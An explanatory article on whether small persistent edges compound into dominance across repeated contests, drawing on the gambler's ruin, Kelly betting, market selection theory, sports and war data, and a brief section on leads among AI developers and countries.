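# Whether small, persistent capability edges compound into dominance over repeated contests

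## What it means for a small edge to compound

Rivals of nearly equal ability often compete repeatedly. Firms compete for the same customers year after year, genetic variants compete for places in the next generation, and countries compete for income and military power. A side with a small, lasting advantage may win slightly more than its share for as long as the rivalry continues, or it may end up with nearly everything. Probability theorists study this question through a betting problem called the gambler's ruin, population geneticists study it in slightly fitter variants, and economists study it in market leaders. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask it too, because AI systems can help build their own successors, and a developer or country that is slightly ahead might use that help to widen its lead.

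Anna and Ben play cards for a stake of one coin a game, and Anna wins 52% of the time. Each game is a contest, meaning one round of competition with a stake that passes to the winner. The 52% is Anna's edge, a lasting advantage in a single contest; in other settings the edge may be a slightly higher growth rate. Anna has dominance if she holds nearly all the coins and Ben cannot realistically win them back. Her edge compounds if her gains from earlier games increase her gains from later ones. Whether her edge compounds or gives her dominance depends less on the 52% than on the rules of play, and people often confuse three sets of rules that produce quite different outcomes.

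### Many contests reveal who is better

Suppose first that Anna and Ben play for a trophy that goes to whoever wins more games, and that neither can be eliminated by losing. Anna wins 52% of the games and loses 48%, so her expected lead after n games is 0.04n. Luck typically moves that lead up or down by about √n. The expected lead grows faster than √n and overtakes it after about 625 games.

| Games | Anna's expected lead | Typical effect of luck | Chance that Anna wins the majority |
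|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 4 | 10 | about 66% |
| 1,001 | 40 | 32 | about 90% |
| 10,001 | 400 | 100 | about 99.997% |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of games needed for it to show, so a player who wins 51% of the time needs about 4,100 games to reach the 90% in the middle row.

Only the certainty changes from row to row. Anna's edge hasn't compounded, because her expected share of the games is 52% in all three rows and Ben is as able to play the next game as he was to play the first.

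Tennis scoring works in much the same way, since a match is a long series of points. Roger Federer told graduates that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points (Dartmouth, 2024). A player with an independent 54% chance of winning each point would win about 60% of games, 76% of sets and 86% of best-of-three matches. Federer's real match record is a little lower, probably because his 54% is an average over easy and hard opponents.

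In other sports, the better side wins less reliably. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) used betting odds to estimate the strength of teams in the four big North American leagues, then simulated games between randomly chosen teams on neutral ground. The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. Baseball's playoff rounds would each have to last about 75 games to favour the strongest teams as reliably as basketball's do.

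The sorting slows further when there are many rivals. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) models a league of N teams in which the weaker team wins any game with the same fixed probability. Neighbours in the ranking then have win rates that differ by roughly 1/N. Because half the edge needs four times the games, each team must play about N² games before such a difference shows. The whole league must play about N³, so doubling its size multiplies the total number of games by eight.

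### Losses can put one side out

Now suppose Anna and Ben start with fifty coins each and play until one of them has none. Anna's chance in each game is still 52% and the stake is still one coin, so a late win is worth no more to her than an early one. By the gambler's ruin formula, she ends with all hundred coins about 98% of the time. She reaches dominance without any compounding, because a player who runs out of coins cannot keep playing to win them back.

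How much elimination helps the better side depends on how many losses each side can survive. In a knockout tournament, one loss eliminates a team. A knockout among N teams needs only N − 1 games to find a champion, but Ben-Naim and colleagues call the format "efficient but unfair". In about 163,000 baseball games from the past century, they found that the team lower in the standings won 44% of the time. With that upset rate, their model gives the best of 64 teams about a 3% chance of winning all six rounds, and the worst team about 0.7%. The tournament still produces a single winner, but luck mostly determines which team it is. A price war between two firms with deep reserves resembles Anna and Ben's contest, but if each firm is one bad year from bankruptcy, it is closer to a knockout.

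### Wins can improve the next odds

The rules could change again so that each win raises the winner's chance in the next game. Anna might spend her coins on lessons, for example, and raise her chance from 52% to 53% and then 55%. This is compounding in the full sense, and the edge does not stay small. The weaker player can also gain the edge, if Ben happens to win the first few games and buys the lessons himself.

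An observer can't easily distinguish this kind of feedback from a fixed edge that becomes visible over a long record. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, explained why using urns of red and black balls, where drawing red stands for an event such as having a job. In one version, people have urns with different mixtures and put back every ball they draw. In another, everyone starts with the same mixture, but each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn. In both versions, people who drew red in the past are more likely than others to draw red again, but only in the second is this because past draws changed what is in the urn, while in the first they are just evidence of what it held from the start.

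To separate feedback from lasting differences between competitors, an analyst has to follow each competitor over time and see whether its chances of winning change with its own record. Pooling many competitors and ignoring the differences between them makes feedback look stronger than it is. Heckman found this problem in data on married women's employment. Past work did seem to raise the chance of later work among women beyond their childbearing years, but methods that controlled poorly for individual differences greatly overstated the effect. Similarly, a company or AI laboratory that ranks first five years in a row may be benefiting from its position, or it may just have been somewhat better throughout.

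### Whose edge, in AI

In arguments about AI the two sides may be two developers, two countries, or AI systems and people.

In contests between developers, the main reason to expect feedback is that AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic argued that the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems. Such acceleration would widen a developer's lead only if rivals gained less from their own AI assistants.

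The contest between countries comes up mostly in arguments about security. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Anthropic has a figure much like Anna's for AI systems against people. Its researchers took 129 moments at which a human researcher had sent a working session off course, and asked various Claude models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments where the human had room to improve, so the 51% does not mean that the model and the humans were equally good in general. The rise over five months is more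 informative, and it came from newer models rather than from any advantage gained by winning earlier rounds.

The most extreme outcome in these debates is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as superiority, in technology and other things, sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than dominance in one market or one technology. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three wars as failures. The superiority required also depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

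### Small differences in growth rates

For countries, the edge is often a higher growth rate, and growth compounds. Two economies that start level and grow at 3% and 2% a year differ by a factor of about 2.7 after a century. At 30% and 20% a year, the factor is about 3,000. If AI makes growth much faster, differences that hardly matter now could become enormous within a lifetime.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, makes a related argument that a country's economic lead could widen even if it is no better at growing than its rivals. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, so an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times the size. But advanced AI might let a country turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output. Growth would then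 speed up as the economy got larger, and "an initial economic lead becomes bigger and bigger over time". Forethought offers this argument tentatively and concedes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

The standard objection is that a country grows faster by trading than by going it alone, but its partners gain from the same trade, so it can outgrow the world only while it is a small part of the world economy. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) models this formally. Each country in the model makes different products. A country that builds up capital faster than average has more of them to sell, which lowers its export prices and therefore the return on further investment. Its growing demand for foreign goods also raises returns everywhere else. Without trade, the countries would grow at different rates indefinitely, but any amount of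 trade gives them the same long-run growth rate, and a country with better technology or policy ends up richer than the others by a stable margin. In the paper's data, growth that was one percentage point faster was associated with a fall of 0.6 points in export prices relative to import prices.

It is uncertain how far this argument can be relied on. The mechanism depends on specialisation, because if one country's goods could perfectly replace another's, its export prices would not fall as it grew. A country whose AI systems and robots could make everything it now imports might escape most of the effect. Acemoglu and Ventura also observe that income gaps between countries widened significantly in the century before 1960, so the stability they set out to explain is a post-war phenomenon. Forethought answers the objection by arguing that a country or bloc with more than half of world output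 could outgrow the rest by cutting itself off. A country with 25% could not, because the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster still. Forethought finds copying the hardest objection to dismiss.

### Four questions that decide a case

The effect of a small edge depends on how the stakes are set. When the stake is fixed and small relative to both sides' reserves, the better side has time to exhaust the other's reserves. When a single loss is ruinous, the result is mostly luck. If the stake grows with the winner's wealth, later wins are worth more than earlier ones even if the odds never change.

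A small edge compounds when winning one contest raises the winner's chances in the next. Revenue from a win can pay for research, and a strong model can help to write its successor. A long run at the top does not establish that winning had this effect.

Diffusion is the spread of the leader's knowledge to rivals through copying, trade, publication, staff moves or theft. According to Forethought, the announcement alone of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, made similar systems much easier to build. The announcement included a graph of performance against computing power. If rivals learn everything the leader knows after six months, the lead stays at six months however quickly the leader moves, although a six-month lead may matter far more when progress is fast.

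Whether a small edge compounds depends partly on whether anything resets the contest by returning rivals to near parity. American sports leagues have a partial reset every year. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer found that between seasons a team's strength moves back towards the league average by 31% in American football, 38% in basketball and baseball, and 46% in ice hockey. They suggest that one reason is the draft, which tends to give the worst teams first choice of new players. At 38% a year, a basketball team that did nothing to renew its advantage would have about 9% of it left after five seasons. One of Heckman's urns has a harsher reset. Each red draw in a run adds red balls, and the first black draw removes all the balls the run added, so the feedback can be strong during a run but none of its effect carries over to the next.

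## Repeated contests with fixed stakes: the gambler's ruin

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal posed an early version of the gambler's ruin to Pierre de Fermat. Two players start with 12 tokens each and throw three dice. The first player takes a token from the second when the dice total 11, which can happen in 27 ways, and gives one up when they total 14, which can happen in 15 ways. No other throw counts, and play continues until one player holds all 24 tokens. The first player's odds of winning each exchange are therefore 9 to 5. In *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*, Pulskamp (2009) calculates that the first player's odds of winning all the tokens are 9¹² to 5¹², or about 1,157 to 1.

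The power is 12 because every sequence of exchanges that wins the game for the first player contains exactly 12 more wins than losses. Swapping the wins and losses gives a sequence that wins the game for the second player. The original sequence is (9/5)¹² times as likely as the reversed one. This is true of every such pair, so the first player is (9/5)¹² times as likely as the second to win the game. As in Anna and Ben's card game, the advantage does not compound during play.

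### The formula

The mirror argument works only if the players start level. For other starting points, suppose that Anna has i of the N coins in play and wins each round with probability p. Let P(i) be her chance of ending with all N. After one round she has either i + 1 coins or i − 1, so

P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + (1 − p) × P(i − 1).

Rearranging this equation, with r = (1 − p)/p, gives

P(i + 1) − P(i) = r × [P(i) − P(i − 1)].

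Each extra coin therefore adds r times as much to Anna's chance as the coin before it. The first coin adds P(1), the second adds r × P(1), the third r² × P(1), and so on. The sum of the first i terms is P(1) × (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r). Since a player who already holds all N coins has won, P(N) = 1, and this fixes the value of P(1). The result is

P(i) = (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − rᴺ).

In a fair game r is 1, every coin adds the same amount, and Anna's chance is her share of the coins, i/N. Norton (2022) goes through the same steps from the loser's side in *The Gambler's Ruin*. Population geneticists also use the gambler's ruin formula to calculate the chance that a slightly fitter variant takes over.

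### What a 51% chance is worth

If Anna wins 51% of rounds, r is about 0.961. Her prospects then depend heavily on how many coins she brings.

| Anna's coins | Ben's coins | Chance that Anna takes everything | Her chance in a fair game | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 50% | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 88% | 50% | 1,904 |
| 100 | 100 | 98% | 50% | 4,820 |
| 20 | 180 | 55% | 10% | 4,509 |

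When each player starts with ten coins, the game usually ends before Anna's edge can outweigh luck. With a 51% chance of winning each round, her expected gain does not exceed the typical effect of luck until about round 2,500. If she starts with a hundred coins, she can survive most of the bad runs before then.

The last row may be the most surprising, because Ben starts with nine times as much money as Anna and is still more likely to lose. His extra money barely affects the result. Even if he had unlimited coins, Anna's chance of never going broke would be about 55%. Most of her risk comes early, while she has few coins, and once she has won many more she is unlikely to lose them all.

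Extra money helps Ben just as little in the third row. Against Anna's 100 coins, he wins 1.80% of the time with 100 coins and would win 1.83% of the time with an unlimited supply. Norton explains that a player with worse odds who reaches a target at all will probably do so early, before the average loss per round has greatly reduced the player's reserves. Each coin Ben adds does, however, prolong the game by roughly 50 rounds.

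When the edge is small and both sides start with the same number of coins, Anna's chance of taking everything depends almost entirely on her edge multiplied by her bankroll. Let d be her expected profit per coin staked, which is 0.02 when she wins 51% of rounds. If each side starts with n coins, her odds of taking everything are (p/(1 − p))ⁿ to 1, which is close to e^(2dn). Halving d and doubling n leaves this approximation unchanged. Against an equally rich opponent, a player takes everything about 98% of the time if she wins 52% of rounds and has 50 coins, wins 51% and has 100, or wins 50.1% and has 1,000.

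The bankroll in this calculation is measured in stakes. A company with a billion dollars that risks a hundred million on each product has a bankroll of ten, and a slightly better company in that position is not much safer than its rival. Even a permanent edge doesn't remove the danger. In Whelan's (2025) *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk*, a player who starts with 100 coins, has a 50.5% chance of winning each round and never stops playing still has a 13.5% chance of going broke.

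### How long it takes

The average length of play follows from a result called Wald's identity: a player's expected total profit equals the expected profit per round multiplied by the expected number of rounds. With 100 coins each, Anna finishes with 200 coins 98.2% of the time and with none otherwise, which averages 196.4. She started with 100, so her expected profit is 96.4 coins. At 0.02 coins a round, earning that takes about 4,820 rounds. In general, the expected length is

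(N × P(i) − i)/(2p − 1).

The average profit per round in a fair game is zero, so that division is impossible, but a related argument gives an expected length of i × (N − i) rounds, or 10,000 in this case.

If Anna and Ben play once a day, 4,820 rounds take about 13 years. If they play once a year, as two firms bidding for an annual contract might, the game takes 4,820 years, far longer than either firm is likely to last. The product rule doesn't account for this delay. A 52% player with 50 coins and a 51% player with 100 are equally likely to win, but the first needs about 1,200 rounds and the second four times as many. One rival can therefore be nearly certain to win eventually, yet show no sign of winning within any period that matters to the people involved.

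### Few large contests or many small ones

Raising the stake reduces Anna's chance of winning. If she and Ben start with 100 coins each and bet ten a round, each has a bankroll of ten stakes, and her chance falls from 98% to 60%. If they bet everything on a single round, it is 51%. The stronger side should therefore prefer many small contests to a few large ones, and the weaker side should prefer the opposite.

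In American roulette, the house has a larger edge, because a bet on red wins 18 times in 38. Norton calculates that a gambler trying to turn 50 units into 100 goes broke 99.5% of the time with one-unit bets and 53% of the time when staking all 50 at once.

In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how a gambler whose chance of winning each bet is a half or lower can maximize the chance of reaching a target sum. The best strategy, which they called bold play, is to stake everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Sheldon Ross proved that a gambler with good odds does best with timid play, which means always staking the smallest amount allowed.

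Suppose Ben has 20 of the 200 coins and wins 49% of rounds. If he bets one coin at a time, he takes everything about once in 2,400 attempts. If he plays boldly, three straight wins take him from 20 to 40 to 80 to 160, and he then stakes only the 40 he still needs. His chance rises to 9.3%. In an unfavourable game, no strategy can raise his chance above his share of the coins, which is 10%. LibreTexts' *Optimal Strategies* gives the proofs and shows that infinitely many other strategies do as well as bold play. For example, Ben could play boldly until he has 100 coins, then stake them all on one round.

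A one-point disadvantage almost disappears if the weaker side can choose the size of the contest. A casino gambler can do this because the house accepts the bet, but a rival may refuse. *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Pontiggia, 2005) studies two players who each want the other's whole fortune and choose their bets separately. If the odds are fixed and a player wins only what the opponent has put down, a big bet risks more without increasing the prize. Both players therefore bet one coin at a time, and if Ben and Anna start with 100 coins each, Ben's chance of winning is again 1.8%.

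Pontiggia gets a very different result when a bigger bet also improves the bettor's odds in that round, much as a larger force is more likely to win a battle. The weaker player then does best to stake everything in every round, the stronger player does best to stake one coin, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players start with 100 coins and the weaker one would win 49% of rounds at equal bets, Pontiggia's formula gives the weaker player about a 48.6% chance of taking everything, compared with 1.8% when stakes are fixed. The edge is the same in both games, so the difference comes entirely from the rules about stakes.

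Sports teams face a milder form of the choice. A team that expects to lose can pick plays with more variable results, and Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, works out how many points it should be willing to give up on average to get them. But bold play isn't always the best choice for an underdog. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* proves that it can fail under some limits on bet size. According to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Dubins found another exception in games where the chance of winning a bet depends on how much the gambler already has.

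### Rare wins and frequent losses

Anna and Ben win and lose the same amount in each round. In many real contests, most attempts fail and an occasional success makes up for the losses. Whelan's examples are venture capital and insurance against market crashes. To see how this affects an edge, he considers an investor who starts with 100 units, stakes one at a time, and stops on reaching 300 or zero. The expected profit is always 1% of the stake, but the investor wins less often as the payoff gets larger.

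| Profit from winning a one-unit bet | Chance of winning each bet | Chance of ruin with a 1% expected profit | Chance of ruin with a 1% expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50.5% | 13% | 98% |
| 2 units | 33.7% | 34% | 91% |
| 20 units | 4.8% | 64% | 71% |

The second column applies to the investor with an expected profit. The 91% figure comes from Whelan's working paper *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs* (2025).

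An investor with no edge would go broke about two-thirds of the time, so a 1% edge makes very little difference at the 20-unit payoff. From the first row to the last, average final wealth falls from 2.6 to 1.1 times the starting amount for the investor with the 1% edge, and rises from 5% to 90% of the starting amount for the investor with the expected loss.

The cause is the variance of each round, which is about 20 times as high in the bottom row as in the top one. The product of edge and bankroll determines the outcome when payoffs are equal, but it must be divided by the variance when they are unequal. A hundred units therefore protect the investor about as well as five would at even odds. Staking less per bet would help the favoured investor, as it helps Anna, although Whelan finds that the size of the stake matters less as payoffs become more lopsided. By the same reasoning, a laboratory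 that is slightly better than its rivals at picking long-shot projects needs far larger reserves for its skill to make a difference than a manufacturer that is slightly better at routine production.

### Rivalries that break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the rounds are independent, the edge is constant, neither side receives new money, neither can leave, and a side that runs out of money cannot return. The steamboat trade between New Jersey and Manhattan came fairly close to meeting these assumptions in the 1820s. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, recounts how the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, cut its fare to zero and offered passengers a free dinner. The Union Line treated its losses as an investment, and the rival Exchange Line, which had smaller resources, collapsed.

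Wiseman shows why firms might fight to the end like this when they could share the market. In his model, the firm with the stronger finances will probably survive a price war, but its finances rise and fall partly by luck, so waiting might lose it the advantage. The weaker firm could offer it a larger share of future profits, but would have no reason to keep that promise if it became the stronger firm. If the firms are patient and no others can enter the market, the price war starts almost at once and lasts until at most one firm is left. Wiseman acknowledges that many more industries have a stable set of competitors. He suggests that some of their firms are impatient, or that the threat of entry deters them from a price war, since a newcomer might take on a monopolist but not several established firms.

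The assumptions of independence and a constant edge are doubtful when rivals choose how hard to try. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models two equally able players who choose their effort in each battle, with the prize going to whoever first gets a set number of battles ahead. When the required margin is large and one player builds a lead, the other stops trying, and the leader's chance of winning later battles approaches 100% long before the end. An early lucky win can therefore have the same effect as an edge in ability. Contests with many battles include American presidential primaries, the patent litigation between Apple and Samsung from 2011 to 2018, and the war between Russia and Ukraine.

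This result is theoretical, and falling behind can instead give a player reason to try harder. Deng and colleagues cite Gelder (2014), where a trailing player may far outperform the leader if defeat carries a severe penalty. Players also sustain their effort better when leads are easy to lose, for instance when victory requires many wins in a row.

New money can keep a losing side competing for years. A backer who gave Ben two coins every hundred rounds would cover his average loss to an opponent who wins 51% of the time. Chinese bike-sharing companies borrowed heavily to fight for market share, as a researcher told Quartz, and cut prices further as their finances worsened. A larger internet company eventually bought Mobike, and Mobike's rival went bankrupt. Ukraine's capacity to fight depends partly on what other governments decide to send. *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, by the Washington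 research centre CSIS, argues that both sides need to be confident that American and European support will last at least another decade.

Many losers quit before they have lost everything. Wiseman describes how Southern Bell Telephone bought a competitor in Richmond, Virginia, in 1903 for a third of the original asking price, after five years of heavy losses. A buyout like this still leaves one winner, but the contest ends sooner and the winner has to pay. Surrender in war has a similar effect. *Moving Forward vs. Inflicting Costs in a Random-Walk Model of War* (Nakao, 2019) starts from the gambler's ruin, with forts in place of coins, and then lets each side give up. In its worked example, two evenly matched sides hold six forts each and surrender after losing five, because the slim chance of victory is then not worth the cost of fighting on. By Nakao's formula, the average war lasts 50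 periods, compared with 72 without surrender. If the winning side can switch from taking forts to inflicting heavy costs, the loser surrenders one fort earlier.

But most wars between states end without a winner. CSIS used figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program to estimate that only 30% end in victory for either side. Tim Sweijs and Mattia Bertolini, of the Dutch research centre HCSS, found that only a fifth of wars since 1945 had a decisive outcome, while almost a third ended in a ceasefire. A settlement leaves the weaker side with some of its resources, and the two sides may not fight again. In Smith and Stam's model in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting if the previous war was long.

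Bankruptcy does not always remove a competitor. Wiseman notes that during the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract business. A rival that drove a railroad into bankruptcy could then face a competitor that charged less.

States used to face a real risk of elimination, and nearly half of those that existed in 1816 no longer do. But violent takeovers have been rare since 1945. In *State Death*, Tanisha Fazal attributes this largely to an American-backed norm against conquest, and warns that takeovers could become common again if American power or preferences changed and the norm eroded.

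## Stakes that grow with wealth

The gambler's ruin problem assumes a fixed stake. Investors, companies and governments usually commit a share of what they have, so their stakes grow as they win and their gains compound. A player who always holds back part of her money never reaches zero, but she can still lose nearly all of it if she stakes too large a share.

### How much to stake

Suppose Anna bets at even money against a casino that accepts any bet. She wins each round with probability p and always stakes a fraction f of her wealth. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of

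g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

per round. The slope of this function is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It equals zero when f = 2p − 1, and her wealth grows fastest at that stake. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the rule for a gambler who gets early results over an unreliable private wire, and investors now call 2p − 1 the Kelly fraction. If Anna wins 51% of rounds, it is 2% of her wealth.

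| Share of her wealth that Anna stakes | Typical result |
|---|---|
| 1% | Doubles every 4,600 rounds |
| 2% | Doubles every 3,500 rounds |
| 4% | Roughly no growth |
| 6% | Halves every 1,150 rounds |
| 10% | Halves every 230 rounds |

Anna has the same edge in every row. Larger stakes hurt her because a win and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel out. If she stakes 10%, a win and a loss leave her with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of what she had. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth, a win and a loss together cost her f² of it, or about f²/2 per round, while her edge earns her (2p − 1) × f. Doubling the stake doubles what she earns from her edge but quadruples the cost of the swings, and the two are equal at a 4% stake. Ziemba and MacLean (2011), in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, use the same 51% chance of winning to approximate a skilled card counter at blackjack. They find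 that a player who bets twice the Kelly fraction earns only the interest on idle cash.

Staking too much can raise average wealth even while most bettors lose money. If Anna stakes 10% for 1,000 rounds, her average wealth across all possible outcomes rises about sevenfold because of a few enormous fortunes, but her median wealth falls by 95%. Kelly noted that a gambler who stakes everything each time has the highest expected wealth but is certain to go broke if the game goes on indefinitely. A company that repeatedly puts half its capital into even-money projects is staking the right amount only if 75% of them succeed, and it will tend to shrink if fewer than 63% do.

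This caution is needed only when the stakes come out of earlier winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest expected return, because a loss this week does not reduce next week's stake.

Even with the right stake, results depend heavily on luck. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives a 92% chance that a player who wins 51% of rounds and stakes 2% will double her money at some point in the first 10,000 rounds. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes 1,000 simulated investors who each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets with an expected profit of 14%. When they staked the Kelly fraction, their median final wealth was about $17,000, but 13% did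 not finish ahead and the unluckiest had $18 left. When they staked half as much, the median was about $8,000 and fewer than 5% did not finish ahead.

A better player can therefore fall behind a worse one. Suppose Ben wins only 50.5% of his bets against the casino and stakes 1% of his wealth each round, his Kelly fraction. His wealth doubles about every 14,000 rounds, a quarter as fast as Anna's would at her best stake. But if Anna stakes more than about 3.7%, Ben's wealth grows faster than hers, and in the long run he will hold nearly all of their combined money.

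### How long a faster rival takes to dominate

If two rivals start level and one grows faster by a constant d a year, the ratio of their sizes after t years is e^(dt). The natural logarithm of this ratio is the log gap. It is 0 at parity and about 0.7 when the leader is twice as large, and here it widens by d every year. At a 99 to 1 split the log gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, so the leader needs

t = 4.6/d years.

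| Difference in growth rates | Years to 2 to 1 | Years to 9 to 1 | Years to 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 69 | 220 | 460 |
| 5 percentage points | 14 | 44 | 92 |
| 25 percentage points | 3 | 9 | 18 |

A lead of one percentage point would take longer to produce dominance than most companies and many states have existed, while a lead of 25 points would take less than a generation.

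Faster growth eventually outweighs a head start. A rival that begins at a tenth of the leader's size but grows five percentage points a year faster catches up after 46 years and is 99 times the former leader's size after another 92. But luck can hide a growth advantage for a long time. If the difference in growth averages one point a year but typically varies by ten points from year to year, the accumulated advantage takes about a century to match the typical effect of luck.

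The losing side need not shrink. If it grows at 2% a year and its rival at 3%, it will be nearly 10,000 times its original size by the time it holds only 1% of the total. It may be comfortable if its relative size does not matter, but relative size does matter in a war or an auction. The formula also assumes constant growth rates, whereas in some models of AI growth rates rise with size.

### The market selection hypothesis

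Economists have used a similar argument to explain why people who make better decisions should end up controlling most resources. In 1950, Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whether through foresight or luck. They need only be better than their actual rivals, because "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that businesses prosper and expand when their behaviour happens to be consistent with maximizing returns, and lose resources when it isn't. Economists could then assume that firms maximize profits even if no manager does the calculation. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts how Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner extended the argument to investors in the 1960s. Cootner expected people who were consistently better at forecasting share prices to accumulate wealth and bring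 prices closer to true values.

Blume and Easley, who coined the name "market selection hypothesis", show how this works in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), using a market with two possible outcomes, A and B. Traders can buy a claim that pays out if A happens and one that pays out if B happens. Each trader spends the same share of wealth on consumption and divides the rest between the claims in proportion to how likely he or she thinks each outcome is. The price of each claim is then the average of the probabilities traders assign to that outcome, weighted by their wealth.

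Suppose A happens 51% of the time. Anna believes this, but Ben thinks the figure is 60%. Whenever A happens, the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's is multiplied by 0.51/0.60, so she loses ground. Whenever B happens, it is multiplied by 0.49/0.40, and she gains more than she lost. On average, the log gap widens in her favour by

0.51 × ln(0.51/0.60) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.40) ≈ 0.0166

per period. This quantity is the relative entropy, a measure of how far Ben's beliefs are from the truth. At that rate, Anna has 99% of their combined wealth after about 280 periods. If Ben instead believes 50%, the gap widens by only 0.0002 a period and she needs about 23,000. The figure of 0.0002 is also Anna's growth rate at the Kelly stake, because a trader who thinks both outcomes equally likely is in effect offering her even money.

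Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved much more general versions of this result. The main conditions are that:

- markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible outcome
- all traders are equally patient
- the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits
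- at least one trader has correct beliefs or learns the truth.

Traders whose beliefs stay wrong then end up with nothing, whatever their attitudes to risk, because they willingly sell what they would own in futures they consider impossible. If A happens 51% of the time in the long run but Ben is sure it will happen 60% of the time, he will sell everything he would own in a future where the rate is 51%, and so he will end up with nothing.

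If no trader's beliefs are correct, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth, and prices stay wrong. The best forecaster in this market therefore comes to dominate it, even if their forecasts are not very good.

### Why better judgment can still lose

Differences in saving can easily outweigh differences in accuracy. In Blume and Easley's example, Anna knows that A happens 51% of the time and reinvests 95% of her wealth each period, while Ben believes the chance is 50% and reinvests 96%. His extra saving shifts the gap between their log wealths by about 0.0105 a period in his favor, roughly fifty times the effect of her better judgment. He has 99% of the wealth after about 450 periods. In the general theory, each trader's survival index is the logarithm of a patience parameter, minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. Any trader whose index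 is below the highest eventually loses everything.

Incomplete markets can produce the same result even when everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley describe traders who are too optimistic about an asset and push its price up. At that price, better-informed traders may sensibly consume more now and save less. As a result, they eventually run out of wealth, while the optimists survive.

Attitudes to risk also matter in the growing economy that Yan (2008) modelled in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate. When preferences are identical, investors with incorrect beliefs eventually lose, but Yan's calibrations showed the process to be "excessively slow". A rough calculation using relative entropy suggests why. Suppose yearly stock returns typically vary by 20 percentage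 points and one of two otherwise identical investors misjudges the average by two points. The relative entropy is half the square of 2/20, or 0.005 a year, so the accurate investor needs about 900 years to reach a 99 to 1 split.

Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn more on average than better-informed traders because they take extra risks. But a strategy with a high average return can still ruin most of the people who follow it, as Anna's 10% stakes show.

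Firms can also fail because their owners take money out. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail eventually. Blume and Easley explain that such a firm keeps only a limited amount of its earnings, which a long enough run of losses will exhaust. Firms that pay out less can survive indefinitely, so the survivors may not be the ones that served their owners best.

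Researchers are still working out which kinds of less rational traders persist. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), which traders persist depends on how the kinds of trader affect one another and on differences in the frictions they face. The model uses replicator dynamics, a set of equations in which strategies spread when they do better than average. Blume and Easley complained in 2008 that economists often chose these equations because they were available, without showing that traders imitate one another in that way.

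### Fair bets that leave one winner

One side can also end up with everything when nobody has an edge. Chakraborti (2002), in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy*, simulated 1,000 agents who traded in random pairs. Both agents in a pair put in as much money as the poorer one had, and chance decided how they divided the total. After 15 million trades, more than 99% of the agents had nothing. Researchers call this the yard-sale model, and in most later versions the agents stake a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a coin toss.

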